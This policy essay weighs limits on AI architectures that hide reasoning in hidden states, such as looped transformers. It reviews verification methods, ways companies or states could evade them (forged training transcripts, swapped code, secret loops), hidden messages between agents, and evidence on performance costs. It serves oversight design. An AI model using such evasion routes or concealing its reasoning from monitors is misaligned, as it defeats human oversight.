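Large training runs are hard to hide because they use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and those chips need large buildings and a lot of power. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to inspect training runs that relies on these physical requirements. But he pointed out that a harmful run can use the same hardware as a harmless one and differ only in its code and data.

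A model's architecture is part of that code. Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Nanbeige4.2-3B's two passes through 22 layers take about as much computation, and the same amount of cache, as one pass through 44 different layers. Someone watching a data centre's power use couldn't tell which of the two designs was running. The feedback channel in a full-bandwidth transformer would be even harder to detect because it adds so little computation.

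Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count architecture among the things that inspectors could check. On their account, a verifier has to establish four things:

- The company trained and ran its declared models as it claims.
- Those models have the properties that the rule requires.
- The company's known data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody is operating a large data centre in secret.

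An architecture rule makes the required property easier to check than usual, because a calculation can replace a long argument about test results. The rule does not make the other items on the list any easier.

Compliance is much easier to verify for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and read their structure. This can also correct the usual description of a model. Ouro has a mechanism for choosing how many passes to use, but Raschka found that the released code seems to run all four passes every time before it selects an output. However, the files don't show the training recipe, which some definitions of readable reasoning depend on, or how many loops a model will run in practice, because whoever runs it can change the number.

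Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect Astra this way. The public learned of its reported design only because an anonymous person told The Information. Raschka thinks the report is very likely right but notes that Pachocki's statement about depth would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

### Signed records

The least intrusive check is a signed description of the model, like the technical file that EU law already requires. The signer can be held responsible for lying, but the signature doesn't help anyone detect the lie.

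Software can tie the description more closely to the model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform where an engineer submits a model, a dataset and the training settings. The platform runs the training and issues a signed list of the inputs and outputs. The list identifies each file by its hash, a short code that changes if the file does, so an outsider can confirm that a model file is the one listed. The prototype handles only classification and prediction from images and tables, so it is still far from being able to handle a frontier language model.

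This kind of record exposes little, because a company can share the hash of its code without sharing the code. But it covers only the jobs that go through the platform, so a company could train an ordinary model there and a looped one somewhere else. It could also truthfully record a model with two loops and later run it with eight.

### People who know the design

Redwood Research suggests that interviews could be enough to confirm a company's depth figures if employees also have a way to report false claims. Many people would know the true figures. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. The engineers who run a looped model for customers would also have to know how many times its layers run, because each pass needs its own space in the cache. An evaluator could ask ten employees separately for that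 number and compare their answers.

Employees also need a way to talk without their employer finding out who said what. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. If every visit lasted the same length of time, a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. An employee could read the company's declarations about their own work there, on a screen that neither the company's representative nor the inspector could see. They could then report that a figure was false without explaining how the model works.

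Schemes that pay whistleblowers are well established in other industries. Baker and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. To discourage false accusations, they suggest paying only when investigators can confirm a claim independently. In AI, the EU has extended its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. These protections would cover an employee who revealed that a company had lied in its technical file about loops, but not necessarily one who revealed only that the loops existed, since the Act doesn't forbid them.

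The Astra leak is the nearest thing to a trial of this method. It revealed to the public and to OpenAI's competitors which technique OpenAI had reportedly used, but not how many loops there were, and outsiders had no way to check the claim. A protected channel could have carried the same information to an inspector with the authority to ask for the number of loops.

A company could defeat the method by sharing the secret with only a few loyal people. This would be hard for a product that hundreds of engineers work on, but easier for an early prototype or a setting that one team can change. Baker and colleagues also warn that fewer people will know what a company is doing as AI takes over more of the engineering.

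### Reading the code

An inspector bound to secrecy could read the model's code and run a depth calculator on it. This is the most reliable way to check a declared model, but it exposes some of the company's most valuable secrets.

The company could limit the exposure by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs only programs both sides have approved. The company would load its code, the calculator would run inside the enclave, and the inspector would see only the result. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected basic versions of this technology to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-resourced state.

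The simplest way to cheat is to show the inspector one program and run another. To prevent this, the inspector can compare hashes of the inspected files and the files running in the data centre, ideally at times the company can't predict. The comparison has to include the settings, because a single number in a configuration file might control the loops.

A company could also disguise what its code does. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to follow a standard structure, with separate functions for running the model, working out how to correct its errors, and updating its weights. Inspectors could then check the last two fairly mechanically and concentrate on the function that runs the model. That function contains the architecture, so the standard structure helps least with the part inspectors most need to check under an architecture rule. Inspectors could also have a capable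 AI model read the code, though they would have to protect that model from theft.

If a rule also covers models trained on a deep model's output, inspectors can't check compliance from code alone. They also need to know where the training data came from. For synthetic data, the company could hand over the program that generated it.

Researchers have calculated depths for open models such as Gemma 3. Evaluators inside companies could do the same for closed ones, but outsiders still have no independently confirmed figure for Astra.

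### Re-running parts of the training

Shavit's proposal would test whether a company really trained the model it declared:

1. Software built into the chips occasionally records a hash of the model weights in their memory.
2. The company keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the company has to produce a transcript that accounts for the weights those chips recorded.
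4. The inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the earlier one, and compare the result with the later one.

The segment passes if the distance ‖W − W′‖ between the company's later checkpoint, W, and the inspectors' result, W′, is below a small tolerance. If the company misreported the architecture, the segment should fail, because training on the same data changes a looped model's weights differently from an ordinary model's.

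Inspectors would repeat only a sample, since repeating everything would take as much compute as the original run. Suppose a company divides its run into 1,000 equal segments and inspectors repeat 20 of them, which takes about 2% of the original compute. If the company lied about a share p of the segments, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is about 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| Share of the run misreported | Chance that the sample includes it |
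|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |

Inspectors who repeat randomly chosen segments of training would almost certainly catch a company that secretly added a feedback channel for the last quarter of training, which is about when Wang and colleagues added theirs. They would probably miss a company that changed the design in a short burst of fine-tuning at the end, so they should always repeat the final segments and choose only the others at random. To detect loops added after training, they would also have to re-run a sample of the model's answers to real prompts.

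The comparison needs some tolerance because nobody can repeat a large training run exactly. Even a different driver can alter the numbers, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), so a mismatch between the hashes of two finished models does not prove a violation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore combines two checks on fine-tuning and on the use of proprietary models. Hashes show whether anyone has altered the records, and a secure enclave repeats blocks of the computation to check whether the results are close enough to the originals.

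In *OVIG* (2026), a customer hires a contractor to train a model, and a committee reruns randomly chosen parts of the training. The contractor gets paid only if every part passes. This protects a customer who has specified the model and wants to know whether the contractor trained it properly. A regulator has a harder problem, because the company that writes the specification may be lying.

Such a company could forge the transcript. Baker and colleagues describe forgeries that join parts of different training runs. Only the few joins would look wrong, so a random sample would probably miss them. In another forgery, the "training" code copies finished weights that the company has hidden in the data.

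Inspectors could make forgery harder by having the company commit to its data and settings before the run starts. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data as it trains, so nobody can list it in advance. Inspectors do have one advantage, because the company must submit its transcript without knowing what tests they will use.

Shavit left a reliable defence against forged transcripts as an open problem, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates this kind of proof as needing research and development. It also discusses chips that would start a large run only after every required party has signed off, which could let a regulator approve the architecture first. Nobody has built a prototype of that system.

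### Measuring from outside

Outsiders can test a public model's no-CoT capability without learning any of the company's secrets. But as with Astra, they can't tell from the score how much is due to loops and how much to better training. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the result. Testing public products also misses any model that a company uses only internally.

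Response time is another possible clue. A model has to run its layers one after another, so a deeper one should take longer to produce each token. But speed also depends on the chips and on how many users share them. A delay of 20 milliseconds per token might mean 60 layers on a busy machine or 120 on a quiet one, so a surprising change in speed would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't be evidence of a breach.

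Sensors inside a data centre could record how much power the chips draw, but power draw is a poor guide to what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and how engineers set it up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator might later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. This would help reveal undeclared jobs, but the proposal deliberately does not address whether the declared jobs comply with the rules.

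Hardware could do more to control hidden messages between agents. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the traffic that large-scale training requires. They designed this to prevent secret training runs, but it should also make it difficult for agents in different groups to share hidden states, which can take thousands of times as much data as text. Agents in the same group could still share them freely.

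### A cooperative company

If a company wants to be believed, it could have a claim like Pachocki's confirmed with existing methods. An evaluator could read the code, interview some engineers and publish the ratio to a known model. The main risk at such a company is an honest mistake. For example, one team might double the number of loops in an internal agent while the report still gives the old figure. The evaluator should therefore check the settings that staff use every day as well as the official description.

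The evaluator would also need a complete list of internal models. It could check the company's list against what staff say they are working on and records of which projects used the most computing.

### A reluctant company under domestic law

A government can make a reluctant company keep records and admit inspectors, and can punish it for lying. Shavit assumes a developer that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Even a modest chance of detection can deter such a company if the penalty is large enough. With a 20% chance of getting caught, a $1 billion fine makes cheating unprofitable unless it is worth more than $200 million. At the same odds, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter only cheating worth less than $200,000.

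Models used only inside a company are the hardest to find, because they have no customers who might notice something odd. Inspectors could ask the company to account for all its computing. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs add up to 68 million, the missing 4 million equal about 5,500 chips running all month. Those hours might have been lost to idle time and repairs, or they might have been used for a hidden prototype.

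Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to leave a margin of error large enough for a small project to go undetected. Their methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Shavit's plan has a similar limit, and many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. An employee who has worked on the prototype may provide better evidence than any sensor.

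### A rival state

A government can put pressure on its citizens to stay silent, and can use its intelligence services to forge records or tamper with chips. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

- security features in the chips
- devices that record traffic between chips
- sensors that measure properties such as power use
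- whistleblowers
- interviews
- national intelligence agencies

They think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that cheaters could probably get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Most of the methods they examined needed years of development, but inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for the missing technology. Re-running another country's training would require a data centre that neither government believed the other could spy on, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

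MIRI's proposed treaty relies mostly on people to police research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of where they live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues consider this monitoring feasible because few people can do the research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development.

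The treaty would also require developers to submit all their code and data before any training run large enough to need approval. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site, check the code against the whitelist, and approve the run in writing. This is the treaty's most direct check on architecture, and it would require each country to show its rival's inspectors how its models work.

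If a government suspected a secret project, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The host couldn't move a large data centre in that time, but it could replace a model's code with something harmless, so inspectors would also need hashes that the chips had recorded earlier. Every member of the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree to the inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on intelligence or treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

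Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI without being noticed. A small team might also escape notice while designing a new architecture and testing it on small models. Training a frontier model would carry a much greater risk of discovery because the team would need thousands of chips and many more people.

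## What limits would cost and whether rivals would follow them

If governments or companies limited opaque designs, developers would lose whatever those designs do better than an ordinary transformer. In published tests with resources held equal, the advantage has mostly been a saving in computation, about 7% to 18% for loops in the largest controlled study. A company can make up for that loss by buying more chips. An ability that only opaque models had would be much harder to replace, and no published experiment is large enough to rule out such an ability.

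### Early results

Coconut did worse than written reasoning when Meta's researchers introduced it in 2024. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) reports results for GPT-2, an old and very small model. GPT-2 solved 16.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered at once, 42.9% when it wrote out its steps, and 34.1% when it used Coconut to reason in hidden states.

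Huginn, the looped research model from 2025, had 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It clearly beat a version without loops on mathematics and science questions, but used far more computation. Arike found it about as good at general knowledge as the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo, an open research model, and worse than later OLMo versions.

In a comment on Arike's review, nostalgebraist objected that a developer with enough compute for latent reasoning "could just make a bigger transformer instead". Compute-matched tests, which give both designs the same number of operations, are therefore needed to show whether a limit on latent reasoning would reduce performance.

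### Loops

*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, is the most careful test of this kind. It used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts but run only a few for each token. The researchers kept computation per token, total parameters and cache size nearly equal across the models. In one model, they ran the middle 6 of its 12 layers twice. To compensate, they cut the width of the hidden state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, then raised the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost parameters.

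The looped models predicted text better at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. The researchers fitted curves to the results and estimated how much training computation a looped model saves in reaching the same accuracy:

| Computation used to train the looped model | Saving |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 6.8–10.0% |
| 10²¹ operations | 14.7–18.0% |
| 10²² operations (extrapolated) | 19.6–23.5% |

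The saving seems to grow with scale, but the last row is very uncertain, with error ranges from zero to about 50%. The looped models also scored higher in 83 of 96 comparisons on 22 language tasks.

Running the layers twice worked better than running them three or four times, because each extra pass forced the researchers to make the model thinner. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes for a similar reason. *SMELT* also discusses less favourable results from Schwethelm and colleagues, who studied dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In those models, running a block of layers r times was only as useful as having about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four passes were equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. With equal computation, the looped models performed worse than those without loops.

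Developers would therefore lose little under a cap of two loops at present, but new methods could change that. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that extra passes fail partly because the model keeps choosing the same experts, and it proposes a design that engages different ones each time. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) reports ways to make loops more efficient, including a cache a third of the usual size and reinforcement learning updates that run twice as fast. If methods like these work in large models, developers could lose a lot under the same cap in a few years.

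### Feeding the hidden state back

The full-bandwidth transformer has shown larger gains. Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models and then taught them to follow instructions. The model in the middle column below used 50% more training computation than an ordinary model would have needed for the same text, and it processed each prompt twice.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | With feedback, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1,000 billion tokens |
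|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

The feedback model took about as much computation to train as an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens, yet it beat the ordinary model trained on 1,000 billion in three of the four tests. That is a substantial saving, but Wang and colleagues didn't try spending the extra computation on a larger ordinary transformer.

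Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) did consider that alternative in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, using a very similar design with 60 million to 778 million parameters. At a fixed model size and with plenty of distinct text, feedback saved up to 48% of the training computation. With very little distinct text, it could add more computation than it saved. If the developer can also choose the model's size, their fitted formula predicts that a larger ordinary transformer would do slightly better with the same training computation. Feedback required 1.20 to 1.27 times as much computation per training token, but it improved the model only as much as 1.10 to 1.19 times as many parameters would have.

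The larger transformer would cost more per use, though, and need a bigger cache. Feedback therefore mainly makes a model cheaper to run, which a company with hundreds of millions of users might value more than a saving in training.

The design of Xiong and colleagues gives a similar result. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters matched an ordinary one trained on 1.38 times as much text. But it processed the text twice during the last quarter of training, which adds roughly 25% to the training compute, so the net gain is only about 10%.

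### Savings and new abilities

These experiments are tiny by the standards of the leading companies. The largest runs behind the *SMELT* curves used about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, and California's threshold is about 45,000 times higher. Frontier developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is awkward when a model carries a hidden state from token to token, because the developer has to replay each answer one token at a time to work out how likely the model was to write it. Wang and colleagues suggest shortcuts but haven't tested them in training. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) describes a design whose hidden computation continues through every prompt and response, but acknowledges that its gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

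Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November, is closer to a commercial product. It has 26 billion parameters and runs 12 of its 24 layers three times. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), it completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming test, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) rated it level with Qwen3.8 27B and found that it used about 2.8 times less computation, although it wrote 38% more tokens. The two models differ in many ways besides the loops, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the loops contributed.

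The company also released a version with an adjustable number of loops. Paul (2026), in *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model*, reports that with one pass and no written reasoning, it could solve problems that take a person about 16 seconds, and with three passes, problems that take 37 seconds. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training.

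This is the best public evidence that loops add an ability as well as saving money. But an ordinary model can solve a 37-second problem by writing out the steps, so a customer who gets the same answer either way gains only speed. The looped model's new ability is solving the problem without writing out the steps, which is what a limit would be meant to restrict. Society would lose much more from a limit if hidden reasoning let models solve problems they couldn't solve with any amount of writing, but none of these experiments shows that.

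### Compared with past progress

If efficiency triples each year, in line with the estimates of past progress that Scher and colleagues cite, giving up the 7% to 18% saving in *SMELT* would set a developer back three weeks to two months. Giving up even the 48% saving that Huang and colleagues found at a fixed model size would set it back about seven months. Giving up the transformer would have set it back nearly two years.

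A broad limit might therefore do little harm for years and then block something very valuable. How likely this is depends on the kind of limit. The transformer largely replaced recurrent networks, whose hidden computation grows longer with every token. In the comment on Arike's review, nostalgebraist attributes much of the transformer's success to giving up that recurrence, which lets developers train on a whole text in parallel. A cap on opaque serial depth imposed in 2016 would have favoured the transformer, whereas a whitelist of approved architectures would have delayed it until regulators understood it.

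### Memory and learning in use

The experiments above test a model on one text at a time, so they don't measure the value of memory that lasts between sessions. An agent that relies on written notes has to reread them each session, and it may have left out a detail that seemed unimportant. Stored activations could preserve that detail and save some of the reading. An agent that adjusted its own weights as it worked could go further and learn a company's habits well enough to stop repeating mistakes. If agents come to work on projects for months, a ban on these methods could reduce their usefulness more than a ban on loops would.

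Text has advantages too. Written notes can grow as needed, while a hidden state has a fixed size and may run out of room when a task produces hundreds of intermediate results. Text may also preserve more of the hidden work than expected. Wang and colleagues took four answers from their feedback model and tried to rebuild its internal states from the words alone. After three passes over the text, the rebuilt states differed from the originals by about 1.2% and led to the same next token in 99.88% of positions. For a model like this, a company could store the text and rebuild the states later with a few extra passes. The answers averaged only 420 tokens, so the method might not work for a month of accumulated memory.

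### The monitorability tax

OpenAI has measured a version of the monitorability tax that doesn't involve loops. It trained a series of models with up to a 100-fold difference in pretraining compute and gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. It then varied how long each model reasoned and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well in science, mathematics and programming.

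A small model that reasoned for a long time could often match a large one that reasoned briefly. It was easier to monitor but needed more computation. In a hypothetical case, a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 25 billion parameters needs 16,000. If the work per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the small model does twice as much computation.

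A company could also use that extra computation to let the large model think for longer. OpenAI found that the small model would then be slightly less capable than the large one but much easier to monitor. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend, and its comparison left out the time users would spend waiting.

The trade-off may get worse as companies do more reinforcement learning. Karthik, Liza and colleagues argue in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* that training a small model to write out all its reasoning costs far more than training a large model of equal ability, because reinforcement learning scales much less efficiently than pretraining.

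### Designs that make models write more

Karthik and colleagues propose an architecture that stops computing early when the next token is easy to predict. An ordinary transformer runs every layer even for an obvious word, and it can use the spare computation to prepare hidden plans for later. Removing that spare computation would save money on each token and might force the model to write down more of its reasoning. A limit on opaque designs could encourage such research, since developers would look for efficiency gains that the rule allowed.

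Karthik and colleagues tried the idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used GPT-5 to rate the coherence of the model's answers to 50 mathematics problems.

| How readily the model stops early | Coherence out of 10 | Layers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never (original model) | 8.9 | 0% |
| Least readily | 8.5 | 4.6% |
| Middle setting | 7.5 | 6.4% |
| Most readily | 1.1 | 22.4% |

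The model learned to stop early on some tokens, but it could skip very few layers before its answers got worse. Karthik and colleagues have not shown that it writes down more of its real reasoning. They warn that it might just produce filler to gain more computing time, and they had not finished the reinforcement learning stage meant to push more reasoning into the text. The idea is promising but too unproven to rely on to offset the drawbacks of a limit.

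### Whether rivals would follow

Chinese developers already know how to build these models. ByteDance produced Ouro, helped write *SMELT*, and developed Recycler, another design that feeds the final hidden state into the next token. Nanbeige has released looped models. An American pledge couldn't keep the techniques from anyone, because Wang, Huang, Xiong and their colleagues have all published their code, as has Bai (2026). In Bai's *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, a looped model with 700 million parameters learned as much from each token as an ordinary model did from 1.7 tokens.

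A national limit on opaque designs might survive even if rivals didn't follow it. If an opaque design is worth only two months of progress, a developer that is six months behind can't take the lead by adopting it alone. Delaney and colleagues would handle a loss that small with a voluntary agreement. But even a small percentage saving can be tempting. Saving 15% on a $1 billion training run is worth $150 million, and hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. Developers with fewer chips would have the most to gain. A larger advantage, perhaps from memory or from many more loops, would make a national limit much harder to keep in place.

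Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't stop people from running the model with extra loops. But a Chinese company that publishes its weights would be easier to check than an American one that keeps them secret.

### Small laboratories and research

A limit without exemptions would burden universities and small companies heavily. Lawyers, reports and outside inspections cost about the same whatever the size of the model, though calculating its depth is cheap. If these compliance costs came to $500,000 a year, they would take 10% of a $5 million annual budget and 0.05% of a $1 billion one. A ban would also stop useful safety research. Thinking Machines Lab released its adjustable model partly so that others could study how loops affect monitoring, and most of the public evidence on that question comes from small looped models.

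Legislators could exempt models below a compute threshold. All the *SMELT* experiments combined used less than a thousandth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But as methods improve, a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. A moving threshold, like the one in Redwood Research's reporting plan, could avoid this.

Any exemption for research also lets people develop opaque designs that a frontier company could later scale up. MIRI's treaty would restrict the research itself for a similar reason. That seems too strict for a rule aimed only at monitorability, because regulators need the experiments to decide whether to keep the rule.

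### The antitrust risk of a pledge

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise by AI companies to avoid opaque designs could be challenged under this law, since the companies would be agreeing not to use a technique that might make their products better or cheaper. They would reply that the promise makes the products safer, but they might have to defend it in court for years.

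On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A signed pledge on architecture would give future plaintiffs much clearer evidence of an agreement than public statements do.

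Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for example, whether companies may agree on a maximum depth or only on how to measure it.

Companies can lower the antitrust risk in the meantime. Each could adopt and publish its own limit, without making it conditional on what the others do. They could send their depth figures to an independent evaluator instead of exchanging technical plans directly. An agreement on how to test monitorability would also be easier to defend than a ban on loops, because companies could still compete on design. But a company acting alone has no assurance that its competitors will do the same, which is the main reason for wanting a pledge. A statute would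 provide that assurance within one country and remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

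## How design rules have worked in other fields

Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to write technical regulations "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. A 1979 trade code that predates the organisation, reproduced in the legal collection Lexaris, has almost the same wording. A law that required doors to be made of 40-millimetre oak, for example, would keep out a foreign steel door that resisted fire for longer, while a law that required doors to hold back a fire for 30 minutes would allow both.

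A cap on loops is a design rule by this distinction, and Hubinger's sabotage test is a performance rule. The words "wherever appropriate" leave room for design rules, but the agreement doesn't specify when they are appropriate, as American air pollution law does.

### When a regulator may prescribe a design

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, covers new factories and power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally limits what a plant may emit and can't require a particular technology. But under subsection (h), the EPA may prescribe a design, a piece of equipment or a working practice if it is "not feasible to prescribe or enforce a standard of performance".

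The exception applies when a plant can't lawfully or physically send the pollutant through a pipe or stack, or when measuring it is impracticable for technical or economic reasons. Inspectors can put a sensor in a smokestack. But a refinery might have 20,000 valves that each leak a little, so it makes more sense to require tight seals and regular checks.

Congress attached conditions that make it harder for a prescribed design to outlive the reasons for it:

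- The EPA must base the rule on technology that has already proved itself, taking cost into account.
- If someone shows that another method cuts emissions at least as much, the EPA must allow it.
- Once a performance standard becomes feasible, the EPA must go back to one.

A company can also ask for a temporary waiver to try an unproven technology that is likely to work better, or equally well at lower cost. The company must show that the technology poses no unreasonable risk. The EPA can grant only as many waivers as it needs to find out whether the technology works. Each waiver must end within seven years, or within four years of the plant starting to operate, whichever comes first.

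Under this test, an AI design rule would qualify if regulators could not measure hidden reasoning or sabotage well enough, and early enough, to enforce a limit on it. That could happen if disputes over how hard to push a model during testing made the results unenforceable. The regulator would still have to allow a hidden-state model shown to be as easy to monitor as an ordinary one, and replace the design rule when the tests improved. The waiver would be a useful template for research exemptions because it bases the number of experiments on what regulators need to learn.

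### Double-hulled oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. A few accidents of this size account for most of the oil that tankers spill, so a regulator can't judge a new ship by its record. Congress responded to the spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers in American waters to have two hulls with a space between them. The act also phased out single-hulled tankers, barring most of them from 2010 onward.

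The evidence for this choice was good but not conclusive. A National Research Council study of 17 tanker designs found that none was best in every kind of accident but that the double hull was among the best value, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. A double hull keeps all the oil in if an accident breaches only the outer hull. Its main rival, the mid-deck tanker, has a watertight deck about halfway down. If rocks tear open the bottom, seawater pressure holds most of the oil below that deck in place.

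The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets global shipping rules, adopted its own double-hull requirement in March 1992. The rule also accepts other designs that protect at least as well against pollution in a collision or grounding, according to IMO guidelines. The United States reserved its position, partly because the rule allowed mid-deck tankers, according to a 1995 Federal Register notice. The Coast Guard's *Alternatives to Double Hull Tank Vessel Design, Oil Pollution Act of 1990* had concluded that no other design was as good in groundings, the most common serious accident in American waters, and recommended no change to the Act to allow alternatives.

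The two sides were partly disagreeing about what to count. In the Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001), a committee explained that both looked at the chance of spilling nothing, the average spill and the extreme spill. IMO had chosen the weights in its formula so that the double hull and the mid-deck would come out as equivalent. The Coast Guard put the most weight on spilling nothing. An invented example shows how much this matters:

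| Outcome of 100 groundings | Double hull | Mid-deck |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with no spill | 80 | 30 |
| Accidents with a spill | 20, of 1 million gallons each | 70, of 100,000 gallons each |
| Total spilled | 20 million gallons | 7 million gallons |

A double-hull oil tanker is the better design if any spill is unacceptable, but a mid-deck tanker spills less oil in total. Regulators comparing two AI designs could face the same choice if one allowed many small deceptions and the other allowed a few serious ones.

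Spills in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, too early for the double-hull rule to have been the reason. The National Academies noted in a 1998 assessment that the first compulsory retirements of single-hull ships came only in 1995, and gave more credit to shipowners' fear of liability and to better inspections. Clearer evidence comes from accidents the Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008, in which double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. Those figures come from a statistical comparison of individual accidents, so other differences between ships may explain part of the effect.

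The National Academies estimated that replacing the world's single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones, and running them for 20 years, would cost about $30 billion more than using single hulls. That came to about 10 cents per barrel of oil, a small cost for each customer.

Shipbuilders could follow the double-hull rule and still build a poor ship. Some saved on internal walls by using one cargo tank across the full width of the vessel. The rule allowed this layout, and more than half of the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 tonnes had it. The National Academies found that these tankers would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hulled tankers with a lengthwise division. In the worst accidents, they performed worse than the single-hulled ships they were replacing. Four of the 19 double-hull designs analyzed could also become unstable while loading or unloading. The committee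 therefore wanted performance criteria for how much oil a double-hulled ship would lose. A ban on loops in a model's architecture could have a similar gap if developers moved hidden reasoning into shared caches.

The option to use equivalent designs made little difference. By 2001 the IMO had approved two alternatives, but nobody had built either. The Transportation Research Board thought American law already left room for equivalents, but the Coast Guard had not accepted any. Since most tankers might visit an American port at some time, owners worldwide built to the American rule.

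In 1998, Congress asked for a fair way to compare ship designs. The board's committee simulated 80,000 accidents involving single- and double-hulled ships of two sizes. It also estimated that a spill 100 times larger did only about eight times as much harm. This favours designs that prevent many small spills over those that only reduce the largest. The committee couldn't test the rival designs because nobody had supplied detailed enough plans. Shipbuilders had little reason to pay for such plans without knowing how the Coast Guard would judge them.

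In 2004 Congress ordered the Coast Guard to publish an index for comparing hulls. The Coast Guard announced it in the Federal Register notice *Environmental Equivalency Evaluation Index* (2005), fifteen years after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. By then shipyards had been building double hulls for over a decade. A similar delay would do more harm in AI, where developers may adopt a new architecture within a year or two.

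Tankers are also an easier subject for a design rule than AI models. An inspector can see how many hulls a ship has, and that number stays the same for the ship's whole life. Engineers know much more about how steel tears than about how a model reasons.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand moved in the opposite direction, from prescribing building methods to requiring results. Builders had complained for years that the old rules were costly and held back new ideas. The Building Act 1991 and the code that came into force in January 1993 let them use any method that met the required performance. Owners could also hire private certifiers, who competed with local councils to approve the work.

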